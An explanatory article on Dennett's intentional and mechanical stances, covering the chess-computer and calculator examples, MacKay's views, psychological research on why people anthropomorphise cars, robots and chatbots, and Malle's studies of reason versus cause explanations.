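# The intentional stance and the mechanical stance: two ways of explaining people

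## What are the intentional stance and the mechanical stance?

The intentional stance and the mechanical stance are two ways of predicting and explaining behaviour. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a thing assumes that it is a roughly rational agent and asks what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Someone who takes the mechanical stance doesn't assume rationality and works from the thing's construction, present condition and the causes acting on it. People use both stances to explain one another. When a man stands under a tree, a passer-by might explain this by supposing that he thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry. When a doctor taps the man's knee and his leg jerks, the doctor explains the movement by the action of a nerve and a muscle, without referring to the man's desires.

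The distinction in this form comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He described the stances and what each is good for in *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), he asked whether anyone would still be responsible for anything if human movement had a complete mechanical explanation.

"Intentional" here comes from the philosophical term "intentionality", which Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explain as aboutness, and does not mean "on purpose". Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are about things, as when someone has a belief about an iceberg, whereas the iceberg itself is not about anything. The intentional stance uses such mental states to explain people.

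### Predicting a chess computer

Dennett's main example is a computer that plays chess. Suppose a human opponent wants to know how it will reply to a move.

If the opponent knows the chess computer's program exactly, he can follow its instructions to work out its reply. He is then taking the design stance, which means predicting what a thing will do from how it is meant to work, assuming that it does not malfunction. The predictor divides the thing into parts and assumes that each performs its function. He can choose how finely to divide it. The parts of the chess computer might be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches. Most predictions about household objects are of this kind. A typist knows that the bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, and has probably never looked inside the typewriter. Gardeners also take the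 design stance when they expect heavy pruning to bring on denser leaves.

The physical stance drops the assumption that the object is in good working order. The predictor looks at the object's physical state and applies the laws of nature. This is the only stance that can predict a malfunction, except when the makers designed the product to fail after a set time. In principle, somebody could predict the chess computer's reply this way by tracing the energy from the keys through the whole machine to the printed output. Dennett calls this "a pointless and herculean labor" because there are too many variables for any calculator to handle. In practice, people keep the physical stance for breakdowns with a simple, visible cause, such as a machine that is unplugged or flooded. Since the stance doesn't assume that the object works properly, a fault can't invalidate it. Its predictions fail when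 there is too little data, too much arithmetic, or a truly random event.

The mechanical stance, which Dennett calls "mechanistic", consists of the design stance and the physical stance. Someone using either one makes predictions without reasoning about what it would be rational to do.

By 1971, on Dennett's account, the best chess programs had become too complex for even the people who wrote them to predict by either method. A player's best hope was to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. A player who does this is taking the intentional stance. He assumes that the machine will work as designed and that the design is good. He then asks which move is most rational, given certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules) and information about the state of the game, including misinformation. The answer may depend on whether the computer has data on its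 opponent's inability to see four moves ahead, or on his weakness for trading knights against bishops.

Such a prediction can fail in several ways. The player may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, or these may not single out one best move. The player may also be worse at chess than the computer and miss the move it will make. Or the program may have a flaw that leads to a bad move, which the player couldn't predict by looking for a good one. Dennett admits that these predictions are "very precarious" and credits their success to the programmers, whose machines play well enough to make the method useful.

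Treating people as rational does not mean assuming they are perfectly rational. Chess players start by assuming that a new opponent has good sense and then look for weaknesses, and Dennett thinks people do much the same with new acquaintances. In a footnote, he notes that a spectator may say, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen", which sounds like the intentional stance. But the spectator is relying on a loose generalisation about how people slip up, not working out what a rational player would do. If somebody tested and refined that generalisation, it would become a prediction from the design or physical stance.

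The method also works on animals. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. We can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about maze experiments or this mouse's training. We assume that it knows where the cat and the cheese are, wants to avoid one and eat the other, and will act accordingly. Dennett described the same steps in 1987, in a passage quoted at length in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010). The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out what beliefs it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, does the same for its desires, and predicts that it will further its goals in the light of its beliefs. Working out what it ought to believe largely means asking what a sensible creature in its position would believe, so the opinion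 of the cat that we ascribe to the mouse comes from our own view of cats.

When a person does something unexpected, the last assumption people give up is that he is rational. They may first suppose that he did not hear, does not know English, or cares about something other than what they had thought. Dennett thinks that people abandon the intentional stance only in extreme cases, and then fall back on a kind of design stance if they have seen enough of the person's patterns of response. His example is an asylum attendant whose patient obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant has stopped reasoning with the patient and can get the result he wants by suggesting the reverse.

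An observer can also move gradually from the intentional stance to the mechanical stance. Suppose a creature infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" when the subject is food, but not when it is danger. The observer could keep the intentional stance and replace the general rule of logic with a list of special rules, one for each subject on which the creature reasons correctly. The list grows with every new lapse. It becomes increasingly hard to predict what the creature will do from what would be sensible, and eventually the observer is describing how the creature works.

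### The desk calculator

Dennett uses a simpler machine to show how the assumptions become unnecessary. Someone points to a desk calculator and asks whether it will show 108 when one multiplies 18 by 6. The natural way to answer is to work it out on paper, get 108, and say yes. This prediction uses no facts about the calculator itself, only the right answer and the expectation that the machine will give it.

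The machine's owner knows that it *should* give 108, but he isn't sure it will, because his wife designed it and she is no mathematician. Redoing the arithmetic wouldn't show whether this machine does arithmetic correctly, so he hands over her blueprints. Taking the design stance means reading them and working out what number the design produces from the inputs 18 and 6.

The case changes if the calculator is an IBM whose design is not in doubt, but its owner has just dropped it. The blueprints are no longer a reliable guide to what it will do, because they show how the machine behaves when it is undamaged. One has to take the physical stance, which means looking for damage and working out what a machine in that state will do.

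The person with the blueprints has set aside the assumption that the calculator is good at arithmetic, because it assumes an answer to the owner's question. He has not denied it, and he may still conclude that the machine will give 108. The same holds for whoever inspects the damage. Predicting behavior without assuming rationality is different from predicting irrationality, and Dennett thinks that much of the apparent hostility between the stances comes from confusing the two. People mostly look for physical explanations when something has broken, so they come to take any physical explanation as a sign of a breakdown. Yet a sound calculator's circuits also *have* to produce 108, given their state and the keys pressed, and nobody concludes that 108 is the wrong answer. The argument seems plainly right for calculators. It is harder to say whether it carries over to people, and Dennett spends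 much of the 1973 paper defending that step.

The blueprints raise a difficulty about the design stance, which, as Vermaas and colleagues point out, Dennett describes in two ways. Sometimes the predictor only assigns functions to parts, and the maker's intentions are irrelevant, as when someone uses an old iron as a doorstop or a mainframe computer as a boat's anchor. At other times the predictor reconstructs the engineers' reasons, and then he is taking the intentional stance toward the engineers. Vermaas and colleagues want to replace the design stance with two stances, one that brings in a designer and one that does not. They have a case, since Dennett's usage does waver, but the problem has little effect on the distinction between the intentional and mechanical stances. A person puzzled by the blueprints may ask what the wife was trying to achieve with some odd component. He is then thinking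 about her beliefs and aims while still treating the calculator as a mechanism.

### Reasons, and beliefs that are merely causes

An explanation can mention a belief or a desire without belonging to the intentional stance. It must also show that the person's behaviour was reasonable given their beliefs and desires. Dennett argues this with pairs of sentences. In one pair, a man's belief that a gun was loaded caused his heart attack, and another man threw himself to the floor because he believed that the gun was loaded. Only the second explanation shows the man's behaviour to be reasonable, since he wanted to live and getting down was sensible given what he believed. The heart attack was neither sensible nor foolish, because it was something that happened to the first man rather than something he did.

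A reason explanation shows how an action is reasonable given the agent's beliefs and desires. Dennett calls this an "Intentional explanation", with a capital "I". The heart-attack sentence is instead an ordinary causal claim in which one of the causes is a belief.

We would check the two kinds of claim differently. Dennett's next pair of sentences is about a man with an obsessive desire for revenge. According to one, the desire caused his ulcers, and according to the other, it led him to follow Jones all the way to Burma. We can test the claim about ulcers as we would any causal claim. If he drank a quart of gin a day, and that was more than enough to produce ulcers, the claim is false, however sure he is that his vengefulness was to blame. But his word carries special weight on why he went to Burma, and nobody would settle that question by collecting statistics on other vengeful men.

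The two explanations in a third pair are more alike. The thought of his narrow escape from a rattlesnake made a man shudder, and he refused to pick up the snake because he thought of that escape. Shuddering fits the danger well enough, but he could defend only the refusal with an argument.

Sometimes either stance can be used to explain the same symptom. A doctor may say that some desire or belief brought on a patient's psychosomatic paralysis, in the way revenge might bring on ulcers. Or the doctor may say that the patient wanted to be paralysed because she wanted people to wait on her and believed that her relatives ought to feel guilty. The paralysis is something she is doing only on the second account. The two accounts can share nearly all their vocabulary, so words like "belief" and "want" don't show which stance a speaker has taken.

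Philosophers disagree about whether reasons are a kind of cause. Donald Davidson and A. I. Melden began the modern dispute, and Dennett does not take a side. He needs only the weaker claim that a reason explanation is not *merely* a causal one, and the pairs seem to establish that. Someone who agrees with Davidson that the belief caused the man to drop to the floor still has to explain how this differs from the way the belief caused the heart attack.

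### Choosing a stance

Dennett calls anything whose behaviour one can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it an intentional system. He defines the term relative to a predictor: a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to work out what it will do. The definition does not require that the thing really have beliefs. One may call what the chess computer has "beliefs", or "belief-analogues", or "Intentional whatnots", and the calculation comes out the same. (Whether beliefs are real is a further question, and Dennett's critics have pressed him on it.)

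This is why Dennett treats the choice of stance as pragmatic. He writes that a player facing the computer is free to do without the intentional stance and "accept its checkmates". The same person can take the intentional stance when he plays against the machine, the design stance when he redesigns it and the physical stance when he repairs it, without contradicting himself.

Even if the choice of stance is pragmatic, some choices are bad ones. Treating the wind as an agent with plans doesn't improve weather forecasts. The intentional stance can also succeed too easily. One can say of a thermostat that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch was the way to get there. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for something more. An animal seeks food in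 many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and he doubts that a physiological account would show what all these episodes have in common. "It was looking for food" does show it. This is a useful addition to Dennett's test. The thermostat's switch closes in only one way and for one cause, so there are no varied episodes for an account of what the thermostat wants to unify.

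Even where it works best, the intentional stance takes for granted the intelligence that a psychologist wants to explain. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would surely win, but he would also win the same bet about any Martians able to hold a conversation, because the prediction depends on what the right answer is, not on how human brains work. To explain intelligence, Dennett says, one has to take the design stance and ask how a creature must be built to get arithmetic right.

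### MacKay's two aspects, and the hunter's tiger

Part of this came from Donald MacKay, a British physicist who went on to study the brain. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) reproduces a chart from a paper MacKay published in 1962. The chart describes a person, Joe, under two headings. In his "mechanical aspect", Joe is a mass of cells that carries signals, forms an information system and organises the behaviour from which others infer that he is thinking or afraid. In his "personal aspect", he thinks, feels, hopes and fears. MacKay filled in the mechanical column for an artificial automaton in much the same way, with wires and valves in place of cells, but put question marks in the personal column.

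MacKay held that it is a misuse of language to say that brains think, since it is people who think, and the same goes for wires. He still allowed that a thing could call for description in mental terms, under two conditions. Its behaviour must show the outward signs of thinking, hoping and so on, when described loosely enough to leave the thing more than one option. The observer must also be rationally able and willing to enter into a relationship with it. No evidence can force that willingness on anyone. MacKay wrote that those who hold back from a sufficiently lifelike artefact suffer from "not a failure of evidence, but a failure of nerve". MacKay (1985), in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, keeps to this view of persons, describing recognition of another person as a commitment that the human appearance requires and that occasionally misfires, as when a visitor to a waxworks asks a wax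 policeman a question.

Dennett took from MacKay the idea that the choice of stance is "up to us", a decision rather than a discovery. MacKay saw the decision as a commitment to someone, while Dennett treats it more like picking a method, and anyone can check how well the method works by counting the predictions that come true.

MacKay and Dennett disagree about what follows from choosing a stance. MacKay thought that once we deal with Joe at the personal level, he has claims on us, and we may no longer tamper with his brain or take his body apart. P. F. Strawson, who contrasted taking part in a human relationship with viewing someone "objectively", as a thing to manage or treat, also gave his distinction a moral side from the start. Dennett replies that MacKay has confused two choices, how to explain something and how to treat it morally. A hunter who stalks a tiger by asking himself what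 he would do if someone were hunting him has taken the intentional stance toward it, perhaps very successfully, and he still means to shoot it. We may disapprove, and Dennett grants that there is a psychological pull toward sparing any creature wily enough to be worth outthinking, but it would be hard to show that the hunter is inconsistent. Similarly, a chess player who dismantles the computer after the game does nothing monstrous.

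Dennett calls the further step the personal stance, which is roughly the intentional stance with moral commitment added. The personal stance presupposes the intentional stance. In Dennett's view, a gardener's devotion to his flowers or a miser's to his coins is not moral commitment, because neither man takes the object of his care to have beliefs or reasons. But a person can take the intentional stance without the personal stance, as with the tiger.

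Communication does not distinguish the two stances either. A man who throws rocks to make an intruder leave is counting on the intruder to see a reason to leave. This is as likely to work on a tiger as on a person, though he has told the tiger little or nothing. Dennett's summary is "Reason, not regard". He means that a chess player can take the intentional stance toward an opponent without any warmth, and that a man can look after his car "in a bath of sentiment" while regarding it as only a machine.

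## Why do people curse a car and then repair it?

A driver who is late for work turns the key and the engine does not start. He tries again, strokes the dashboard and says "come on, please". On the third try he calls the car a stupid, ungrateful heap. Then he opens the bonnet, tightens a loose battery cable and drives off. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, says in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that people sometimes just start the car and press the pedal, and at other times pet the dashboard and plead.

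The driver repairs the car without asking what it wants. He takes the design stance when he reasons that turning the key should send current from the battery to the starter motor, so if the motor is silent, something along that path has failed. He takes the physical stance when he looks at the cable and sees that the metal isn't touching.

### Is the curse a case of the intentional stance?

Drivers who plead with a car or insult it do not seem to be taking the intentional stance, although they use words that people normally address to someone who can understand them. Taking that stance means working out what an agent would sensibly do and expecting it to do that. A driver who really thought that the car wanted to make him late would expect it to start once he had missed his meeting, and he might try pretending that he was in no hurry. Drivers don't do this. Pleading comes a little closer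 to a prediction, since there is no point in it unless it might work, but few drivers expect it to. Calling the car "stupid" conflicts with the stance's assumption that an agent will act sensibly.

The curse "It hates me" predicts nothing and gives only a poor reason for the breakdown, because the car's hatred would account equally well for a failure to start, a stall at the traffic lights, or a smooth journey to a meeting that goes badly. The stalled car also fails Jonathan Bennett's test, as the thermostat did, because there are no varied episodes for its supposed wishes to tie together.

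A driver who curses his car may really attribute a mind to it, if only for a moment. Epley says of a car that doesn't start, "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it." The driver may instead be pretending, like a child who scolds a doll while knowing it is a doll. Or he may be doing neither. People learn to show anger at other people through insults, threats and blows, and they may do the same to whatever gets in their way, as when someone swears at the table on which he stubbed his toe. Basil Fawlty, the hotel-keeper in a British television comedy, thrashes his stalled car with a branch, a scene that Richard Dawkins uses in an argument about punishment.

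Anger at computers fits this last reading better than it fits a real attribution of mind. Chicago Booth notes that people curse a computer that crashes just before a big presentation, although they know it can't be out to get them. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants*, a study of voice assistants, mentions that yelling at a faulty computer may ease the user's burden. Yelling could do that even if the user had no view about the computer's mind.

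Dennett remarked that a man can look after his car "in a bath of sentiment" while regarding it as only a machine. He was writing about affection, but the point holds for anger too. How someone feels about a thing doesn't settle how he explains it, so a driver can curse his car and then repair it without contradicting himself.

The way people think about a car can still affect what they do with it. *Use does not wear ragged the fabric of friendship* (Chandler and Schwarz, 2010) describes two experiments that led car owners to think of their cars in human terms. These owners became less willing to replace their cars and gave less weight to quality when deciding. This does not show that they believed their cars were alive, since someone can keep an old coat out of loyalty without believing it is alive. But a driver who thinks of his car as an old friend has one more reason to repair it rather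 than scrap it.

### What leads people to see a mind in a thing

Psychologists call it anthropomorphism when people attribute human characteristics, motives or feelings to something that isn't human. The term is broader than the intentional stance. Someone who thinks a pickup truck has an angry face is anthropomorphising it, even if he doesn't use that anger to predict what the truck will do.

In a classic 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed about thirty people an animated film of simple geometrical figures moving around a screen and asked them to describe what was happening. According to *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013), all but one described a human drama in which each shape had its own intentions and feelings. Heider later wrote that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when seen purely as movement, but becomes a unified structure once the viewer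 sees motives in it.

Unlike the stalled car, the shapes in the film pass Bennett's test, because a viewer who decides that one shape is chasing another can connect a dozen separate movements and roughly predict the next. But people tend to look for a story in a film, and a viewer who sees a chase may be quite right about what the film-makers meant, since they arranged the movements. The experiment shows how readily people describe movement in terms of motives, but it doesn't show whether any of the viewers thought that a triangle had motives.

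Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that three factors affect whether people anthropomorphise something. The first is how readily the thing brings to mind what they know about human beings, and a face or a voice helps it do so. The second is the wish for company. The third is the wish to understand and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation.

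The wish for company has some experimental support. In one study by Epley, Waytz and others, people who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire were more likely to give human traits to "Clocky", an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its sleepy owner. But loneliness is unlikely to explain why the driver curses his car, and effectance seems to fit his case better. Waytz, Gray and colleagues use a car as their example in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010). The car seems mindless while it responds predictably to the driver, but it may seem to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward under braking or stalls on starting.

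Waytz, Carey Morewedge, Epley and others tested the idea in a set of experiments published in 2010. In the first, people who reported that their computers malfunctioned more often also credited them with more of a mind. This is only a correlation. People already inclined to see a computer as wilful may also notice and remember more of its faults.

Three further experiments dealt with that problem by varying the device. Participants judged gadgets and robots that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and in all three experiments they attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. They may have done this because they wanted to make sense of a puzzling device, as the theory holds, or because they took unpredictability as a sign of a mind, since a device that doesn't follow instructions behaves rather like a person.

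In the best test of the motive to predict, everyone watched videos of the same robot, but the researchers paid some participants, chosen at random, to predict what it would do. The paid participants afterwards rated the robot as more humanlike than the others did. This is good evidence that wanting to predict a thing makes people think of it in human terms, and it fits Dennett's view of the intentional stance as a method of prediction.

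It is less clear that the method helps them. In another experiment from the same set, participants watched short films of moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively. Afterwards, they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. But nobody checked their predictions, and Waytz himself asks whether anthropomorphising a computer would help anyone beat it at chess. Dennett would say that it does, because programmers build chess computers to find good moves. That reasoning doesn't extend to a car, which isn't built to choose when to start. *On seeing human* and the experiments after it therefore cover both a method that works on some objects and a separate feeling of mastery that people can have about nearly any object.

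Lack of control has a similar effect to unpredictability. In a 2003 experiment by Barrett and Johnson, which Waytz also describes, participants watched an electromagnet move marbles. Those who controlled the magnet rarely spoke of the marbles as having intentions, while those without control did so significantly more often. The driver has also lost control, since he turns the key and nothing happens.

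Even so, the wish to understand can't fully explain why people curse a car. By the third try, the driver can predict that it won't start. A driver who knows exactly what is wrong, because he left the headlights on all night, may still swear at it. The remaining explanation is that something bad has happened to him. Morewedge found in 2009 that people who played money games with an unknown partner were more likely to think the partner was an intentional agent, rather than a mindless computer, when they lost money or got an unfair share. Waytz and colleagues suggest that bad events make people search harder for causes, and that someone who has been wronged looks for a culprit, whether a person, an animal or God.

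A driver looking for the cause of a stall can stop when he finds the loose cable, but the cable won't satisfy him if he wants someone to blame. The most plausible explanation seems to be that his anger is of a kind normally directed at a person, so he treats the car enough like a person to shout at it. He then needs the car to start, and he can only work out how to start it by taking the mechanical stance.

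Brain scans have not settled whether someone who curses a car believes it has a mind. When participants in the 2010 experiments considered unpredictable gadgets, brain regions used for thinking about other people's minds became more active. Epley concludes that seeing a mind in a device "may not be mere metaphor". That goes further than the result allows, because someone who was only pretending would presumably also have to think about a mind. Other scans suggest the opposite. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a study by Chaminade and colleagues in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a small humanoid robot and a random number generator. Although the researchers told players that the robot was intelligent and had a strategy for winning, two of the regions most closely linked with thinking about minds, the medial prefrontal cortex and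 the temporoparietal junction, responded only to the human. Later studies have partly revised this finding.

### Robots and chatbots

People have more to explain about a robot than about a stalled car, and researchers have tried to measure which stance people take toward robots. This is difficult because, as the psychologist Raymond Mar points out, merely asking people whether a thing has intentions suggests to them that it might.

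In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) avoided the direct question by offering two descriptions of the same event. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. In one story, reproduced in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019), iCub receives three coins and looks at them. Participants moved a slider toward the explanation they found more plausible, either that iCub thinks it deserves more or that it is counting. Scores ran from 0 for a wholly mechanistic answer to 100 for a wholly mentalistic one.

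The average was 40.73, a slight lean toward the mechanistic side. A score of 0 would require every participant to push every slider to the mechanistic end, so it is unsurprising that the average was reliably above 0, a result Marchesi and colleagues stress. The range of averages for single stories is more informative. It ran from 10.07 to 78.16, so the situation mattered a great deal even though the robot was always the same. Among the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 leaned toward mechanistic descriptions overall and 27 toward mentalistic ones. People in this group seldom left the slider near the middle for a given story.

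The researchers tried to run a comparison with a human in place of iCub, but had to give it up because participants found the task very strange and thought the person in the photographs seemed robotic. A phrase like "calibration of motors" can reasonably describe iCub's arm, but few people would accept it as an explanation of why a colleague reached for a cup.

Datteri objects that the questionnaire shows whether people attribute mental states to the robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them, which the intentional stance also requires. Suppose two owners of a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery both say that it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most sensible given that desire and belief. The other relies on a rule he has picked up, that when the machine wants to recharge it turns toward the room where it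 believes the dock to be. Both will predict a turn toward the kitchen. But the second owner may have other rules too, for instance that in certain conditions the machine spins round once and stops, and in those conditions their predictions will differ. Only the first owner is taking the intentional stance. Datteri suggests calling the second owner's approach a "mentalistic design stance".

The objection is strong, and it applies to cars as well. A driver who says his car "doesn't like cold mornings" is using the language of desire, and unlike the driver who curses, he is making a real prediction. But he bases it on past winters, not on what it would be sensible for a car to do in the frost. "Doesn't like" is a convenient way to state his generalisation about how the machine behaves.

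Datteri also doubts that the mechanistic answers are free of mental states. One of them says that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements", and tracking a hand arguably requires an inner representation of where the hand is. When 14 philosophy graduates rated early drafts from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), the supposedly mechanistic sentences averaged 4.3, close to the middle, so Marchesi and colleagues rewrote 15 pairs.

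An experiment on infants suggests what a better test might look like. Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one group of twelve-month-olds a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its goal. A second group saw the ball take the same path with no obstacle in the way. Both groups then saw the ball with nothing to avoid. The infants who had seen it go around the obstacle were more surprised when it curved again than when it went straight, even though they had already watched it curve. They seem to have expected the ball to take the sensible route. The iCub questionnaire doesn't test for that kind of expectation.

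People who describe a robot as wanting things may not think it really does. In *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers in a pilot study whether today's robots have genuine thoughts and intentions. Forty-seven said no, 16 said they didn't know and only 3 said yes. Asked whether robots can have thoughts and intentions in principle, 34 said no, 20 didn't know and 12 said yes. Participants then considered claims about thinking, such as whether it requires a nervous system, and chose again. Sixty gave the same answer as before.

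Thellman and colleagues distinguish believing something, which is involuntary, from accepting it, which is a decision to treat it as true for some purpose. They take the steadiness of the participants' answers as a hint that the answers expressed beliefs. This modestly supports the view that people, including the driver who curses his car, can talk to machines without believing they have minds. The support is limited because the study used a small convenience sample and because the participants answered calmly, while a driver stranded in the rain may half believe what he would deny on a questionnaire.

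People's opinions of chatbots shift more easily. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues studied 470 American adults with little or no knowledge of AI. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models, the programs behind chatbots, as machines that predict the next word, useful tools, or companions. A fourth group saw no video. Everyone then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, making choices, feeling love and getting hungry.

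The companion video raised the average rating to 3.37, compared with 2.89 among people who saw no video. Some of the increase probably came from viewers repeating what the narrator had said. The average for the five capacities the narrator mentioned, such as understanding how others feel, was 5.12, compared with 4.13 without the video. But the average for capacities the video never mentioned was also higher, at 3.05 compared with 2.66.

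The machine video did not reliably change how people rated language models on capacities such as remembering, knowing things and making choices. People who had just heard that the models simply predict the next word gave an average rating of 4.54, compared with 4.58 among people who had seen no video.

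## When do people explain someone's behaviour by causes and not by reasons?

Dennett thinks that people take the intentional stance toward other adults from the outset, treating them as having beliefs and desires. People give up this stance step by step, in his view, when the predictions they base on it fail.

Suppose Tom tells Ruth that a meeting has moved to the third floor, and she goes to the second. Tom will probably assume that she didn't hear him, or that someone has since told her it moved back. Either way, he still treats her as rational and changes only his view of what she believes, since going to the second floor makes sense if she thinks the meeting is there.

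If Tom finds out that Ruth heard him correctly and spoke to nobody else, he may allow for a particular weakness. Perhaps she is hopeless about rooms but sharp about everything else. Similarly, a new acquaintance may become unreasonable whenever someone mentions his brother. We don't expect this at first, but after it has happened twice we allow for it and go on reasoning with him about other things.

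The last step is to drop the intentional stance, as the asylum attendant does with his contrary patient. Someone without the attendant's long experience of the patient would then have little basis for predicting the patient's behaviour, since we rarely know enough about a particular person's physiology to take the physical stance. Dennett gives surgery for epileptic seizures as an exception.

The steps overlap. "Ruth is hopeless about rooms" is a generalisation about the mistakes she makes, and it doesn't make going to the second floor reasonable. Tom is therefore already partly using the design stance, while treating her as rational in everything else. The attendant still relies on the patient's understanding, because nobody can defy a suggestion he hasn't understood. The attendant's method resembles what Datteri calls a "mentalistic design stance".

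Dennett argues for this account with familiar examples rather than data. The psychologist Bertram Malle has collected thousands of everyday explanations of behaviour, and they support part of Dennett's account.

### Four explanations of Anne's speeding

*F.EX* (Malle, 2000), a manual for researchers who classify explanations, divides them into four kinds. In one example, a woman called Anne drives above the speed limit. The manual gives explanations of two kinds, her wish to be on time and her failure to look at the speedometer, and explanations of the other two kinds are easy to add.

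| Kind of explanation | Why was Anne speeding? | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | She wanted to be on time. | Why she decided to speed |
| Causal history of reasons | She is an impatient person. | How she came to have reasons like that |
| Enabling factor | The road was empty. | How she was able to do it |
| Cause | She didn't look at her speedometer. | Why she sped without meaning to |

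A reason is something that a person had in mind when she decided to act and that seemed to her to count in favour of acting. Malle's coders identify reasons by checking whether they can add "and that was her reason for choosing to". For example, Anne wanted to be on time, and that was her reason for choosing to speed. The phrase doesn't fit if Anne has a stomach ache because she ate too many cherries, since she didn't choose to have a stomach ache.

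*Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) sets out two assumptions that people make when they give a reason. One is rationality, which Dennett also requires of a reason explanation. The other is that the person was aware of the reason. "Anne invited Ben for dinner because he had helped her paint her room" makes no sense if Anne doesn't know that Ben helped.

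People use causes to explain unintentional behaviour, and Malle calls such explanations "mechanical". Anne's good mood, for example, has no purpose. She may not know that the sunshine cheered her up, and a friend may notice that she is grinding her teeth from nerves before she does. A desire can also cause something without being a reason for it. Anne's wish to do well may be her reason for studying all night, but it only causes her nervousness about the results, just as the belief about the gun only caused the heart attack in Dennett's example.

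Some explanations cite the causal history of a reason, meaning the factors that led to it. If Kim doesn't vote, someone may say that she is lazy, or that her whole family is apolitical. Kim didn't think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". Her reason may have been that she trusted none of the candidates, and her laziness or upbringing helps to explain why that seemed reason enough. Knobe and Malle make the same point about Jessie, who punishes her son. Explaining this by one of her traits gives a factor behind her reason, not the reason itself.

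Enabling factors, such as skill or opportunity, explain how someone managed to do what she intended. An empty road lets Anne speed, but it doesn't explain why she wanted to. Malle and his colleagues did not include enabling factors in their later comparisons of how people explain their own behaviour and that of others.

These categories only partly match Dennett's stances. Giving a reason belongs to the intentional stance, and giving a mere cause belongs to the mechanical stance. But someone who says that Kim didn't vote because her family is apolitical cites a cause while still taking the intentional stance, because they assume that Kim decided not to vote and are explaining what led to that decision.

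The wording of an explanation doesn't always show whether it gives a reason or a cause. "I yelled at him because he broke the window" and "I yelled at him because it was so hot outside" both mention something outside the speaker. The broken window is a reason, since the speaker knew about it and thought it justified yelling. The heat is part of the causal history. It may have made the speaker more irritable, but few people would give it as grounds for yelling at someone.

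People look for reasons only when they think the behaviour was intentional. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) summarises a model of this judgement that Malle and Knobe published in 1997. People call an act intentional when they think that the person wanted some outcome, believed the act would lead to it, intended to perform the act, had the skill to do so, and knew what he was doing. On this model, a beginner who aims a dart at the bullseye and hits it has not done so intentionally, because he lacks the skill. Anne didn't speed intentionally either, because she wasn't looking at the speedometer and didn't know that she was speeding.

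### How often people give reasons

In the first of six studies by Malle and colleagues, 139 students recalled the last time they had tried to explain their own behaviour or experience and the last time they had tried to explain someone else's. Of the 216 behaviours and experiences analysed, 106 were unintentional. Dennett's order of retreat, in which people try reasons first and fall back on causes when reasons fail, doesn't apply to these. A student who wonders why she burst into tears starts with causes, because she never thought of the crying as something she had decided to do.

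Across the studies, 44 per cent of all explanations gave the person's reasons. Another 23 per cent mentioned a mental state as a cause or as part of a causal history, as in "she is grinding her teeth because she is nervous". Only 5 per cent referred to a stable personality trait. These figures cover both intentional and unintentional behaviour, so the percentage of explanations that give reasons must be considerably higher for intentional acts alone.

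People favour reasons even more when they explain their own behaviour. In the third study, pairs of students talked for about eight minutes at a time about an upsetting or confusing event, and the researchers picked the explanations out of the recordings. Nobody had asked the students to explain anything, so this is good evidence about everyday habits. For each of their own intentional acts, they gave an average of 1.23 reasons and 0.21 causal histories, or about six to one. For other people's acts, the averages were 0.85 and 0.40, or about two to one.

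The same difference appeared in every study. Malle and colleagues combined nine of them, with over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations, and estimated the difference at 0.69 standard deviations, which is fairly large for social psychology. They also found two smaller differences. Observers more often explain an act by what the person wanted than by what she believed. When observers do mention a belief, they are more likely than the person who acted to label it as a belief. For example, a woman who has turned on the sprinkler says that the plants were dry, while her neighbour says that she *thought* they were dry.

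These results replace the view, proposed by Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett in 1972, that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's to lasting dispositions. Textbooks have repeated this view for decades, but when Malle pooled 173 studies of it, the average effect was close to zero. The view also treats all explanations that refer to the person as the same sort, including "she is lazy" and "she thought the candidates were crooks". Knobe and Malle argue that this grouping has no benefit. The data support them, because a difference between how people explain themselves and how they explain others appears when researchers separate reasons from the background to reasons.

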